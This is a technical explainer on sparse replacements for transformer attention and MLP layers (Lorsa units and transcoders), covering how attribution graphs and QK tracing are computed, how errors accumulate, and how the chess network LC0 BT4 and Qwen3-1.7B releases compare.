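Leela Chess Zero (LC0) is an open-source chess program that learned by playing against itself. Lin and colleagues studied BT4, one of its transformers, which chooses moves at grandmaster level without searching ahead. In their puzzle tests, it found 99.6% of checkmates in one move and 70.7% of checkmates in five. Its input is a chessboard, with one token for each of the 64 squares. Each token can attend to every other, whereas tokens in a language model attend only to themselves and earlier tokens.

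BT4 has 15 layers, a 1,024-dimensional residual stream, and 32 heads per layer. Lin and colleagues trained a Lorsa module and a transcoder for each layer. Each has 16,384 units, with 30 active on each square, so one board has 57,600 active units before pruning. The training data was 800 million tokens, or 12.5 million board positions, from games on the chess website Lichess.

BT4's attention layers also have a module called Smolgen, which models relations between squares. Lin and colleagues built the same module into Lorsa and initialised its parameters and the query and key weights from the original network. Following Wang and colleagues, they initialised the output weights within the subspace that the original heads write to. They also used an auxiliary loss to further reduce the number of dead units.

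Building Lorsa to match the original attention layer makes that layer easier to approximate, but the replacement also inherits whatever is hard to interpret in Smolgen. Sparse units simplify what moves between squares, but not necessarily how the network computes which squares to attend to.

### Qwen3-1.7B

The second system is a language model. OpenMOSS announced Complete Replacement Models (CRMs) on 12 February 2026, with a write-up called *Bridging the Attention Gap*, according to the news log in its *Llamascopium* software documentation. The sparse units for Qwen3-1.7B came out as Llama Scope 2 in April 2026, according to the *Qwen3-1.7B* page on Neuronpedia, a website where researchers browse features and generate attribution graphs. The first Llama Scope, from 2024, was a set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B.

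Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users generate CRM graphs for their own prompts. Triangles are Lorsa units and circles are transcoder features. Selecting a triangle shows the unit's z-patterns on example texts, along with the features that contributed most to its attention.

The release pages give fewer settings than Lin and colleagues do. Each Lorsa module has 16,384 units, eight times the width of the residual stream, with 64 active per token. Neuronpedia's page for one layer's module, *13-LLAMASCOPE-2-LORSA-16K-K64*, shows "No Configuration Found" where the training settings would be.

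| | LC0 BT4 | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 15 | 28 |
| Residual stream dimensions | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Lorsa units per layer | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Active Lorsa units per position | 30 | 64 |
| Transcoder features per layer | 16,384 | not on the release pages |
| Training tokens | 800 million | not on the release pages |
| Initial query and key weights | copied from the original heads | not on the release pages |
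| Initial output weights | within the subspace the heads write to | not on the release pages |

The release pages also omit the number of separate attention patterns per layer, so it is unclear how specific an explanation of one unit's attention can be. If OpenMOSS kept the sharing scheme that He and colleagues used, the Lorsa modules alone have about 3.8 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model they explain.

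### Which system came first

Lin and colleagues describe their chess system as, to their knowledge, "the first sparse decomposition of a full transformer". They define this as breaking down both the MLP and the attention layers with sparse dictionary learning, a family of methods that includes SAEs, transcoders and Lorsa. Ge and colleagues had already met that definition in May 2024, when they combined attention SAEs with transcoders in GPT-2 Small and traced circuits through both. Five of the six researchers on that paper also co-wrote the chess paper, which cites it as a source for transcoders.

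The attention SAEs in GPT-2 Small still depended on the original attention heads, so Lin and colleagues may have been the first to publish a paper that applies trained replacements for both attention and MLP layers to a full-size model. He and colleagues had tried the same combination in 2025, but only in a two-layer transformer.

Even the narrower claim depends on how one counts OpenMOSS's own work, because the chess preprint is dated 14 April 2026, two months after the team announced Complete Replacement Models for language models.

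## Computing the graph: what a unit moves and why it attends

Running the original model once on a prompt gives researchers the nodes of the graph, and they then have to calculate the arrows. An attention unit needs two explanations, one for the information it moves and one for where it attends. Ordinary arrows show which features supply the information. A separate calculation called QK tracing lists the features that determine where each unit attends.

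### Arrows into and out of an attention unit

A Lorsa unit at position i has the activation

z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_V · x_j)

The residual stream x_j is also a sum. It contains the token's embedding, the vectors that earlier features wrote at position j, the error vectors from earlier layers and some constant bias terms. Feature s adds a_s d_s to it, which is its activation times its decoder vector. Substituting this into the formula for z_i gives one term for each feature:

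a_s × (d_s · w_V) × A_ij

This is the weight of the arrow from s to the attention unit. It depends on how active the feature is, how closely the direction the feature writes matches the direction the unit reads, and how strongly the unit attends to the feature's position. If s is an attention unit in an earlier layer, its activation and output vector w_O replace a_s and d_s. For an error node, the correction vector replaces a_s d_s.

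Suppose a unit at the second "Aunt" in the Aunt Sally prompt gives 0.8 of its attention to "Sally". One feature there represents the name "Sally", with an activation of 5 and a dot product of 0.4 with w_V, so its arrow has a weight of 5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.6. Another feature represents first names in general, with an activation of 3 and a dot product of 0.1, so its arrow has a weight of 0.24. Apart from the bias terms, the arrows from all the nodes at "Sally" add up to the z-pattern entry for that word. The z-pattern shows how much of the activation came from each word, and the arrows divide that amount among the word's features.

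The unit writes the vector z_i w_O at position i, and this vector is part of the input to any later node that reads from that position.

| Arrow | Weight |
|---|---|
| Feature s at position j to an attention unit at position i | a_s × (d_s · w_V) × A_ij |
| Attention unit to a transcoder feature t at the same position | z_i × (w_O · e_t) |
| Attention unit to a later attention unit at position k | z_i × (w_O · w_V′) × A′_ki |
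| Attention unit to the logit for token y | z_i × (w_O · u_y) |

Here e_t is the transcoder feature's encoder vector, w_V′ and A′ belong to the later attention unit, and u_y is the vector the model uses to compute the score for token y. As in transcoder-only graphs, researchers treat the normalisation denominators as constants, which multiply each weight.

The arrows into an attention unit explain how large z_i is, but they don't fully explain why the unit is active. TopK keeps only the units with the largest activations, so whether a unit appears in the graph also depends on the activations of the other units. He and colleagues also set negative activations to zero, but this made almost no difference because the units TopK selects nearly always have positive activations.

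One backward pass can give all the arrows into a target. For an attention unit, the researcher places the vector A_ij w_V at each position j in the unit's input and takes its dot product with what each earlier node wrote there. In transcoder-only graphs, Hanna and Ameisen include only the 7,500 most influential features, because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

### One dot product instead of many chains of heads

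In a transcoder-only graph, the original attention heads carry information between features at different positions. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies these graphs to the model Gemma-3-4b, gives the weight of an arrow from s to t as

a_s × (d_s · J · e_t)

The matrix J combines every frozen step between the two features, including all the attention heads in the layers between them, every order in which one head can feed another, and the residual stream that bypasses the heads. At each layer of GPT-2 Small, information can pass through one of 12 heads or skip them all, which gives 13 options. If three attention layers separate the two features, there are 13³ = 2,197 routes, before counting the different positions where a route can stop along the way.

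Many of these routes contribute very little, but one arrow can still depend on many heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compared GPT-2 with a version trained further so that most attention weights became zero. In one case, more than 40 heads were involved in the ordinary model and five in the sparse one. Across ten graphs, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution behind each arrow. This method makes attention easier to explain by changing the model, so the resulting graph describes the new model rather than the original GPT-2.

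In a joint graph, every attention layer between two features has its own nodes or error nodes. Information that moves through two attention layers therefore passes through two Lorsa units, and the graph shows both. No arrow contains a chain of hidden heads, and J reduces to a single dot product between what one unit writes and what the next unit reads. The graph is longer, though, because a single arrow from a "Sally" feature to a "say Sally" feature becomes two arrows with a Lorsa unit between them.

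These dot products also don't depend on the prompt, because d_s · w_V comes from trained weights alone. The prompt affects only the activations, the attention weights and the denominators. In principle, researchers could therefore look for pairs of units that work together across many prompts. He and colleagues tried to find units whose outputs feed the queries or keys of later units, as happens in induction, but their early attempts failed.

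### Splitting the attention score into pairs of features

A Lorsa unit computes its attention scores in the same way as an original head:

score_ij = (W_Q x_i · W_K x_j) / √d

The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in x_i when x_j is constant and linear in x_j when x_i is constant. Since both vectors are sums of features, multiplying out the product gives a sum over pairs:

score_ij = Σ_s Σ_t a_s a_t (W_Q d_s · W_K d_t) / √d + remaining terms

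The query features s are active at position i, which the unit attends from, and the key features t are active at position j, which it may attend to. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out this expansion for original heads. Besides the pairs of query and key features, the expansion has terms that pair a query feature with the key-side bias, a key feature with the query-side bias, and the two biases with each other. Reconstruction errors add further terms, and all the terms sum exactly to the score.

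As an example, He and colleagues explain a Pythia-160M unit that predicts a repeated "you". The unit reads mainly from features for "you" and "your", and its output strongly activates a feature that promotes saying "you". Its attention depends on different features. On the query side, the most important ones represent the current word, such as "with", "thank" or "do". On the key side, they represent "you" and a preceding "with", "thank" or "do". The unit therefore attends to an earlier "you" that followed the same word as the current one. The researchers identified the query and key features by removing each feature from the unit's input and recomputing the attention pattern, instead of ranking the terms of the expansion.

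For Qwen3-1.7B, Neuronpedia displays the results of QK tracing in a panel next to the graph, with two kinds of contributor. A pairwise contributor is one query feature combined with one key feature. A marginal contributor is a single feature with its effects summed over everything it combines with on the other side. For a query feature s, the marginal contribution is

a_s (W_Q d_s · W_K x_j) / √d

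This is quick to calculate because the whole vector x_j replaces the list of key features. There are many more pairs, since their number is the product of the active feature counts at the two positions. The query marginals, plus the query-side bias and error terms, sum to the full score, and so do their key-side counterparts. Adding the two lists would therefore count the score twice.

Marginals can also hide which features work together. Kamath and colleagues examined a variant of the Aunt Sally prompt in which the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text stops after the second "Aunt Mary". Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sue". In the heads they examined, a "Mary" feature on the query side interacted with a "token after 'Mary'" feature on the key side. Separately, a "name of aunt or uncle" feature, present on both sides, interacted with itself. Combinations across the two pairs contributed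 little. A list of marginals would include all four contributors but would not show that the heads were using two separate rules.

Many current models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Lorsa modules for these models apply the same rotations, so a feature pair's contribution also depends on the distance between the two tokens. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) shows that moving the rotation into the token vectors preserves the bilinear form. The expansion therefore still works, but a list of features may not make clear that a unit attended to one of two similar words because that word was nearer.

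Another assumption is that features trained to reconstruct a model's activations are also the right ones for explaining its attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) avoids this by finding features directly in the queries and keys, without training a sparse autoencoder.

### Kamath and colleagues' results on the original heads

Ge and colleagues used this expansion on GPT-2 Small in 2024. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues turned it into a general method for attribution graphs and called it QK attribution. They applied it to the original heads, so they first had to identify which heads to explain.

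They measured each head's share of an arrow, which they call its head loading. For a source feature s and a target feature t in the next layer, the loading of head h is

a_s × a_t × (v_t · W_O W_V v_s) × A_ij

v_s and v_t are the two features' decoder vectors, and the matrices and the attention weight belong to head h. The formula only works if no chain of several heads can connect the two features, so the graph needs nodes after every layer. Kamath and colleagues tried getting these nodes from multitoken transcoders, SAEs on the attention outputs, and SAEs on the residual stream. They chose residual-stream SAEs because the other two accumulated errors from layer to layer, until error nodes dominated the graphs. They didn't test Lorsa, but it also replaces attention outputs with an approximation and could have the same problem.

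Their results show how much of a computation can depend on attention. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. In both graphs, features on "banana" fed the features behind the answer, and the differences between these inputs didn't explain why the answers differed. The difference was in which heads attended to "banana". One set did so when the colour matched, and another did so when it didn't. A pair of features for yellow and banana raised the attention scores of the first set and lowered those of the second. When they suppressed a yellow feature and added a red one in the queries of these heads, the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

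The method also filled the gap in the multiple-choice example about the end of the Second World War. The heads that carried "B" to the answer generally attended to features for correct answers, and did so more strongly when the prompt called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues could not fully trace how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

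If Lorsa replaced the attention layers in the banana example, the two sets of heads would ideally appear as different units, one active for yellow and the other for red. The graph would then show the difference directly, with no need to calculate head loadings. Nobody has published this comparison, and Lorsa units might not separate the behaviour this cleanly.

### The softmax

The expansion explains a score, but the attention weight also depends on the other positions' scores. A high score has little effect if another position has an even higher one.

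As a toy example, take a Lorsa unit at the second "Aunt" that can read from only three positions. Its scores are 3, 1 and 0, and the values it reads (w_V · x_j) are 2, 0.5 and 0. Suppose 2.5 of the first score comes from one pair of features. The query feature represents that the current word is "Aunt", and the key feature on "Sally" represents that the previous word was "Aunt". Neither feature writes in the direction the unit reads, and the pair affects no other score.

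| Position | Value | Score | Attention | Score without the pair | Attention without the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sally" | 2 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| "visiting" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Second "Aunt" | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.19 |
| **Unit's activation** | | | **1.74** | | **0.87** |

Removing the pair halves the unit's activation. But if the attention pattern is constant, the arrow from the query feature to the unit has a weight of zero, because d_s · w_V is zero. The arrow from the key feature also has a weight of zero, so a researcher who looked only at the arrows would conclude that neither feature mattered.

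QK tracing would put the pair at the top of the list for "Sally", with a contribution of 2.5. However, this number is in units of score, and the size of its effect on the activation depends on the other positions. The example can be changed in two ways to show how the list could mislead:

- Suppose the query feature also raises the other two scores by 2.5. It would still rank first for "Sally", but removing it would leave the attention pattern exactly as it was, since the softmax depends only on the differences between scores.
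- Suppose instead that a feature on "visiting" lowers that word's score from 4 to 1. Without this feature, the unit would attend mostly to "visiting" and its activation would fall to 0.89. This is almost as large an effect as removing the original pair, but the feature would not be on the list for "Sally" at all.

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their method calculates the contributions at every position, including the negative ones, but they have to look for the important cases of suppression by hand. QK tracing on Lorsa units has the same limitation if it ranks contributions to one score at a time. Neuronpedia's statement that the contributors "tell us why a LORSA feature attends from one position to another" is therefore a little too strong.

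A gradient would account for the other positions, but it is accurate only for small changes in score. In the toy example, the activation changes at a rate of A_ij (value − z_i) per unit of score, which is about 0.22 for "Sally". Multiplying by 2.5 gives an estimated drop of 0.54, but the actual drop is 0.87. The estimate is too low because "Sally" already has most of the attention, so small changes in its score have less effect per unit than large ones.

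Franco and colleagues' method, ACC++, deals with the softmax directly to trace why an original head attended to a particular token. It splits the head's query-key matrix into separate directions and treats whatever each earlier component writes along one direction as a candidate signal. It ranks the signals with Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient over a path between two inputs and so avoids the error in the estimate above. It then removes the highest-ranked signals one by one, recomputing the attention for all positions each time, until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold.

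An earlier version of their method used a linear approximation to attention. With the new version, the average graph shrank from 205 nodes and 639 arrows to 85 nodes and 154 arrows on a task where GPT-2 Small has to identify the indirect object of a sentence. In the larger Gemma-2 2B, it shrank from 7,086 arrows to 215. Part of this reduction comes from a more precise definition of the candidate signals, so the softmax doesn't account for all of it. Even so, the reduction suggests that explanations based on scores can include many features that make little difference to where a head attends.

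Franco and colleagues don't need a replacement model, so they avoid its reconstruction errors. But by their statistical test, only 63% of their signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Their method isn't specific to the original heads, so the same removal test could be used on Lorsa units.

### What stays frozen in a joint graph

Joint replacement doesn't remove the frozen attention patterns from the graph. Every arrow into a Lorsa unit contains A_ij, fixed at its value from one run on one prompt. If a researcher used the arrows to predict the effect of removing a feature, the prediction would ignore any change in where the units attend. In the toy example, it would be wrong by half of the unit's activation.

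The frozen pattern now belongs to a narrower unit, which is an improvement. If the unit has one meaning, the features in its query and key lists should mostly concern a single behaviour. Sharing queries and keys limits this advantage, because all the units in a group have the same list of contributors.

The two explanations also use different scales. Arrow weights add up to a unit's activation, while QK contributions add up to an attention score before the softmax. There is no simple conversion between them, so adding a QK contribution to an arrow weight doesn't give a meaningful total.

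This affects how researchers should prune the graph. They usually keep the nodes with the most influence on the output, which they calculate by following the arrows. A feature that matters only because it directs attention may have no strong arrows leading to the output. If researchers count only the ordinary arrows, they could remove the "current word is Aunt" feature from an induction graph, even though induction depends on it. The feature would then appear only in the QK panel, and its own causes would be missing from the graph.

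### Measuring arrows by steering

Lin and colleagues avoid frozen patterns by measuring the effects in the original chess network. Their technique is called feature steering. For a feature f with activation a_f and decoder vector d_f, they change the residual stream h to

h̃ = h + α a_f d_f

They then let the rest of the network run normally. With α = −1, this removes the feature's contribution. The effect of f on a later feature g is the relative change in g's activation:

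effect = (a_g after steering − a_g before) / a_g before

The effect on a chess move is the change in the probability that the network gives to it. Lin and colleagues construct the graph for one move, which they call a reasoning pathway, in four steps:

1. Steer each active feature with α = −1 and record the change in the move's probability.
2. Keep the features with the largest effects.
3. For every pair of these features, steer the earlier one and record the relative change in the later one. Attention and MLP layers count as separate stages, so an attention unit can have an arrow to a transcoder feature in the same block.
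4. Draw an arrow wherever the effect isn't zero, then remove the weaker arrows.

In the toy example, steering the query feature would give an effect of −50%, whereas the frozen calculation gives zero. The main advantage of steering is that every attention pattern can respond to the change. But the number doesn't show whether the feature changed where the unit attended or what it moved. QK tracing distinguishes between the two.

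In a linear graph, an arrow is a direct effect, and the arrows into a feature add up to its input. A steering arrow also includes every indirect effect. If feature A activates B and B activates C, steering A changes C, so the method draws an arrow from A to C even if A has no direct effect on C. Steering arrows into a feature don't add up to its input, and a long chain of features can look like a densely connected group.

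Steering can also make effects look smaller or larger than they are. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed features in some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's heads, later heads partly compensated by attending where they had not attended before. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they could get the same change in the output by suppressing features in fewer than half as many heads. Such compensation would make a steered feature seem less important. TopK can instead exaggerate an effect. If activations are measured after TopK, a small decrease can push a feature below the cutoff and count as a 100% loss.

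Steering also takes more compute than building a linear graph. One chessboard has 57,600 active units, and measuring each one's effect on a move takes a separate steered run unless researchers narrow the list first. Building a linear graph takes only one backward pass per target.

Finally, Lin and colleagues' graphs have no error nodes. The original network does all the computation, so whatever the sparse units failed to reconstruct still influences the later features and the chosen move, but that influence is missing from the graph.

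## How errors from both replacements add up

No sparse module reproduces its layer exactly. A linear graph represents this error with error nodes, and Lin and colleagues' chess graphs leave it out. In the full replacement model, where the sparse units run without the original layers, the error stays in the residual stream and distorts the input of every later module.

### How an error travels through the layers

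Take one module, either attention or MLP. Let x be the residual stream that reaches it in the original model, and x + e the distorted one that reaches its replacement in the full replacement model. F is the original module and F̂ is the sparse one. Since each module adds its output to the residual stream, the error after this module is

e′ = e + response + own error

response = F̂(x + e) − F̂(x)

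own error = F̂(x) − F(x)

The response is the change in the module's output caused by the error in its input. The module's own error is the error it would make even with the right input. The equation is exact, and applying it to each module in turn gives the error at the end of the model.

Separate training reduces only the own error, because the modules never see distorted inputs.

An original attention layer adds no error of its own, because F̂ and F are the same, but it still responds to the errors of earlier transcoders. In a 28-layer model such as Qwen3-1.7B, an error from the first MLP passes through 54 more modules whether or not the attention layers are replaced. Replacing them adds 28 places where new errors enter. The Lorsa modules could also respond more or less strongly to earlier errors than the original attention layers do.

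As an illustration with invented numbers, take a model with 56 modules, alternating between attention and MLP. Suppose that each sparse module adds an error of length 1, and that every module, original or sparse, lengthens the incoming error by 5%. The first module's error passes through the other 55, so it ends up 1.05⁵⁵ ≈ 14.6 times as long. To get the total error, we add the lengths if the errors are aligned (all pointing in the same direction) and the squared lengths if they are independent (pointing in unrelated directions).

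| Length of the final error | Independent errors | Aligned errors |
|---|---|---|
| Only MLPs replaced | 33.0 | 140.2 |
| Attention and MLPs replaced | 47.9 | 287.3 |
| **Ratio** | **1.45** | **2.05** |

The ratios come from pairing each attention layer with the MLP after it. The attention error passes through one more module than the MLP error, so it ends up 1.05 times as long. Including the attention errors multiplies the total error by 1 + 1.05 = 2.05 if the errors are aligned and by √(1 + 1.05²) = 1.45 if they are independent.

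The 5% growth per module strongly affects the total errors but barely changes the ratios. If each module shortened the incoming error by 5% instead, the ratios would be 1.38 for independent errors and 1.95 for aligned ones. The ratios depend more on the relative quality of the two replacements. If Lorsa's own errors were twice as long as the transcoders', replacing attention would multiply the final error by 2.33 with independent errors and by 3.10 with aligned ones.

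Real errors probably fall between the two cases. If the model builds up a rare concept over several layers and none of the sparse modules has a feature for it, each module leaves out a vector in much the same direction, so the errors align. Unrelated mistakes in distant layers are closer to independent. Errors can also partly cancel, which would make the total smaller than in either case.

### Wrong patterns and errors that spread

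An error that reaches an MLP affects that MLP's output only at the error's own position. In an attention layer, the same error can spread to other positions and change which positions the layer reads from.

The attention score multiplies a query by a key, and both can be wrong. If the error is e_i at the reading position and e_j at the position it reads from, the score (leaving out the division by √d) becomes

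(W_Q (x_i + e_i)) · (W_K (x_j + e_j))

Multiplying this out gives the original score plus three extra terms, one from the query error, one from the key error and one from both errors together. The softmax then computes each attention weight from all the distorted scores.

In the toy example from the previous section, a unit at the second "Aunt" had scores of 3 for "Sally", 1 for "visiting" and 0 for its own position, and an activation of 1.74. Suppose errors lower the "Sally" score to 2 and raise the "visiting" score to 2. The unit now gives each of these words 0.47 of its attention, and its activation falls by a third, to 1.17, although the values it reads haven't changed. A 10% error in the value at "Sally", with the attention pattern unchanged, would change the activation by just under 10%.

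Lorsa units share queries and keys in groups, so one distorted attention pattern changes every unit in the group. If this pushes some units out of the K largest activations, TopK selects others in their place, and later modules receive different features, not just weaker ones.

Errors also spread through the values. In a language model, an error at one position can reach every later position that attends to it. In the chess network, every square can attend to every other, so a single layer can carry an error from one square to all 64. Attention averages over positions, which reduces the error if the errors are independent. For example, a unit that attends equally to 16 positions with independent errors of the same length receives an average error a quarter as long. If the error is the same at every position, averaging doesn't reduce it.

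The first token of a text is a particular risk because models often attend heavily to it. *Cross-Layer TopK* trained and tested its cross-layer transcoders without tokens whose activations were more than 20 times as large as the average, and almost all of these were first tokens. Discarding them makes training more stable, but a full replacement model has to process the first token too, and nearly every later position can read from it.

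Distorted attention patterns also occur when only the MLPs are replaced. Replacing the attention layers too adds patterns that are wrong even when the input is correct, because a Lorsa module may not have learned where the original heads attend.

### Errors per layer and across the whole model

Lin and colleagues measured how accurately each module of their chess system reproduces the original layer's output, using two quantities:

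norm error ratio = average length of the error / average length of the original output

explained variance = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the original output)

Every Lorsa module and transcoder had a norm error ratio below 0.3 and an explained variance above 0.6. Lorsa's explained variance was lowest in the middle layers, and Lin and colleagues link this to information moving in more complex and nonlinear ways there.

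The limit of 0.3 on the norm error ratio allows a squared error of about 9% of the output's squared length, while the limit of 0.6 on explained variance allows 40% of the variance to go unexplained. These percentages differ because part of the output is the same on every input, and that part adds to the length but not the variance. A transcoder can reproduce it with its constant term alone. If one module were at both limits, this constant part would make up more than three quarters of its output's squared length. Explained variance is therefore the better guide for circuit tracing, which has to explain what is specific to one input.

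Explaining only 60% of the variance is not unusual for a middle layer. *Cross-Layer TopK* studies transcoders for the MLPs of Qwen3-8B. A version with ten active features per layer left more than 40% of the variance unexplained in layers 15 to 19. However, the chess modules have three times as many active units, and the two models are too different for a close comparison.

These figures all measure each module's own error, because each module received the original model's residual stream. Lin and colleagues' appendix on replacement faithfulness doesn't report how well the network plays with all 30 modules replaced at once. Their checkmate puzzles would be a natural test, since the original network's scores on them are already known.

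For Qwen3-1.7B, Neuronpedia's release page gives no reconstruction figures, no loss for the full replacement model and no rate of agreement with the original's predictions. The blog post that announced the graphs, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Johnny Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), doesn't give them either. The most likely place for such figures is OpenMOSS's own write-up, *Bridging the Attention Gap*. Someone who generates a graph on Neuronpedia can't tell from the release pages how well the sparse units would predict the next token on their own.

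The nearest comparison is the 50% agreement that Ameisen and colleagues found with only the MLPs replaced. Their prompts excluded easy predictions, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Agreement rose as they increased the number of features from 300,000 to 10 million. It was also higher for CLTs than for per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features.

A joint model for Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, compared with 18 in Ameisen and colleagues' model. It also uses separate modules for each layer and adds Lorsa's errors to the transcoders'. These differences suggest lower agreement, other things being equal. But the models also differ in size, training and number of active features, so the 50% figure can't be used to estimate the joint model's agreement.

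### How much of a graph runs through error nodes

In the local replacement model, researchers add the error F(x) − F̂(x) back after each module, so it does not accumulate. The next module then receives an undistorted input, and the output is exact.

The correction is a vector that no sparse unit produced. Suppose a feature at the second "Aunt" has an input of 10, with 6 from features and 4 from a Lorsa error node. The graph gives the correct total but explains only 60% of it in terms of features.

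Errors also affect the explanation of attention, because the correction vectors are part of the queries and keys. For instance, if features account for 90% of the query and 90% of the key, and all their contributions to the score are positive, pairs of features account for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the score. The other 19% comes from pairs that include at least one error.

Ameisen and colleagues measure the explained share with two scores. The replacement score measures it over whole paths from the prompt to the output, and the completeness score measures it over the inputs to individual nodes. Both use the absolute values of the arrow weights, scaled so that the weights into each node add up to 1.

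The replacement score is the probability that a random walk backwards from the predicted token ends at a prompt token rather than an error node. At each step, the walk follows an incoming arrow with probability equal to the arrow's scaled weight. It stops at prompt tokens and error nodes because they have no incoming arrows. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the prediction more.

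*Cross-Layer TopK* reports both scores for four kinds of CLT on Qwen3-8B, averaged over the same 100 prompts. Each CLT has 32,768 features per layer, and they differ in how they choose which features are active.

| How the CLT chooses active features | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned threshold for each feature (JumpReLU) | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
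| Same number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Budget shared across layers and texts in a batch | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Budget shared across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The replacement scores (around 0.6) are lower than the completeness scores (around 0.9) because small losses accumulate along a path. If 10% of every node's input comes from error nodes, the completeness score is 0.9, but a five-step walk back to the prompt avoids error nodes with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, close to the measured replacement scores.

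Paths are longer in a joint graph because each step between positions becomes two. If three of the five steps cross positions, the path grows to eight steps and the replacement score falls to 0.9⁸ = 0.43, even if the completeness score doesn't change. Lorsa's error nodes would probably lower the completeness score too, judging by Kamath and colleagues' experience with other sparse approximations of attention.

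A joint graph could score lower than a transcoder-only graph without being a worse explanation, because it has more to explain. In a transcoder-only graph, the original heads move information between positions without error, and this counts as fully explained in the scores. Such a graph could score 1 on both measures without explaining why the model read from "Sally". The scores also don't measure QK tracing, which is the main thing a joint graph adds.

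The choice of prompts favours transcoder-only graphs too. *Cross-Layer TopK* uses only prompts whose next token is rare, not too easy to predict, and absent from the rest of the prompt. This last condition excludes the "Aunt Sally" prompt and most other cases of induction, where the attention pattern matters most. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also calculates replacement scores on prompts without repeated target tokens.

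More active units can also raise the score without making the units any better. The JumpReLU CLT has the worst reconstruction in the table but the second-best replacement score, probably because it has the most active features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* gives the extreme case of using all of a layer's original neurons as nodes. The replacement score is then 1 because nothing is missing, but the graph is no easier to interpret than the original model. A fair comparison between a joint graph and a transcoder-only graph would therefore require the same prompts and a similar number of active units.

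### Training on the final output

One remedy is to train the modules on the final prediction as well as on each layer's output. Researchers run the original model and the full replacement model on the same text and add the difference between their predictions to the training loss. They usually measure this difference with the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. Each module then learns from inputs distorted by earlier modules' errors, so training can reduce its response to those distortions as well as its own error.

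*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests a small version of this on the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B, a language model from Google. The researchers kept only the most active neurons in each layer. Without further training, this reconstructed the MLP outputs worse than a constant average, and the KL divergence was high. They then trained a linear map on the neurons' combined output to reduce both the reconstruction error and the KL divergence. The KL divergence fell below that of transcoders, but the reconstruction error remained much higher. Adding further terms improved the reconstruction but not the KL divergence.

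This is good evidence that much of the reconstruction error has little effect on predictions. It is weaker evidence that neurons make better replacements than transcoders, because the neurons had the advantage of being trained on the KL divergence.

Researchers could try the same approach on a joint model with little compute by keeping the Lorsa units and transcoder features fixed and training one linear map on each module's output. In Qwen3-1.7B, each map would have 2,048 × 2,048 ≈ 4.2 million parameters, or about 235 million for all 56 modules. A unit would still activate on the same inputs in the original model, so its label would still apply, but it would write a different vector.

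During the extra training, modules may learn to correct one another's errors. If the replacement for layer 5 makes a consistent mistake, the map in layer 20 could learn to cancel it. The predictions would improve, but the arrows out of layer 20 would include a correction that the original layer 20 never makes. Comparing each module's own error before and after the extra training would help detect this. If the KL divergence falls while the modules' own errors rise, they are probably compensating for one another instead of imitating the original layers more closely.

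### Sharing sparsity and features across layers

A fixed number of active units suits some layers much better than others. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, ten active features per layer left 5 to 12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and less than 4% in the last layer. When the layers shared a total of 360 active features, the CLT used 12 to 14 features in most of layers 10 to 22 and fewer than one on average in the last layer.

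Moving features towards the middle layers improved the reconstruction in the first 27 of the 36 layers and worsened it in the last nine. On average, the unexplained variance fell only from 27.6% to 27.1%. But an error in a middle layer passes through more modules than one near the end, so the change may help the full replacement model more than the average suggests.

If Lorsa and the transcoders share a budget, the layers with the largest outputs could take most of it unless the outputs are rescaled. *Cross-Layer TopK* rescaled the MLP inputs and outputs in every layer to the same typical length, then ranked features by how much they wrote. If researchers did the same with attention outputs, a 10% error in a layer that writes little to the residual stream would count as much as a 10% error in a layer that writes a lot.

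Attention features could also span several layers, as CLT features do for MLPs. With the same number of active features, Jermyn and colleagues' two-layer SAE had a normalised error roughly 0.3 lower than two single-layer SAEs. They chose layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model because these had the clearest induction heads, so other pairs of layers may have less in common.

They also combined cross-layer versions of attention-output SAEs with a CLT. This gave a better trade-off between error and sparsity than a CLT with ordinary attention SAEs, and it simplified the graphs somewhat. However, some of the features had to read the attention outputs, because the residual stream at one position isn't enough to predict what attention will bring from other positions. The original attention layers therefore had to keep running. A cross-layer version of Lorsa could avoid this, since its units read from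 other positions directly.

### Larger dictionaries

Giving each module more units, or allowing more of them to be active, reduces its own error. *Cross-Layer TopK* reports that, over the range tested, unexplained variance was proportional to m^−0.16, where m is the number of features per layer, and to k^−0.13, where k is the average number active in each layer. Doubling the number of features therefore reduces unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features reduces it by about 9%.

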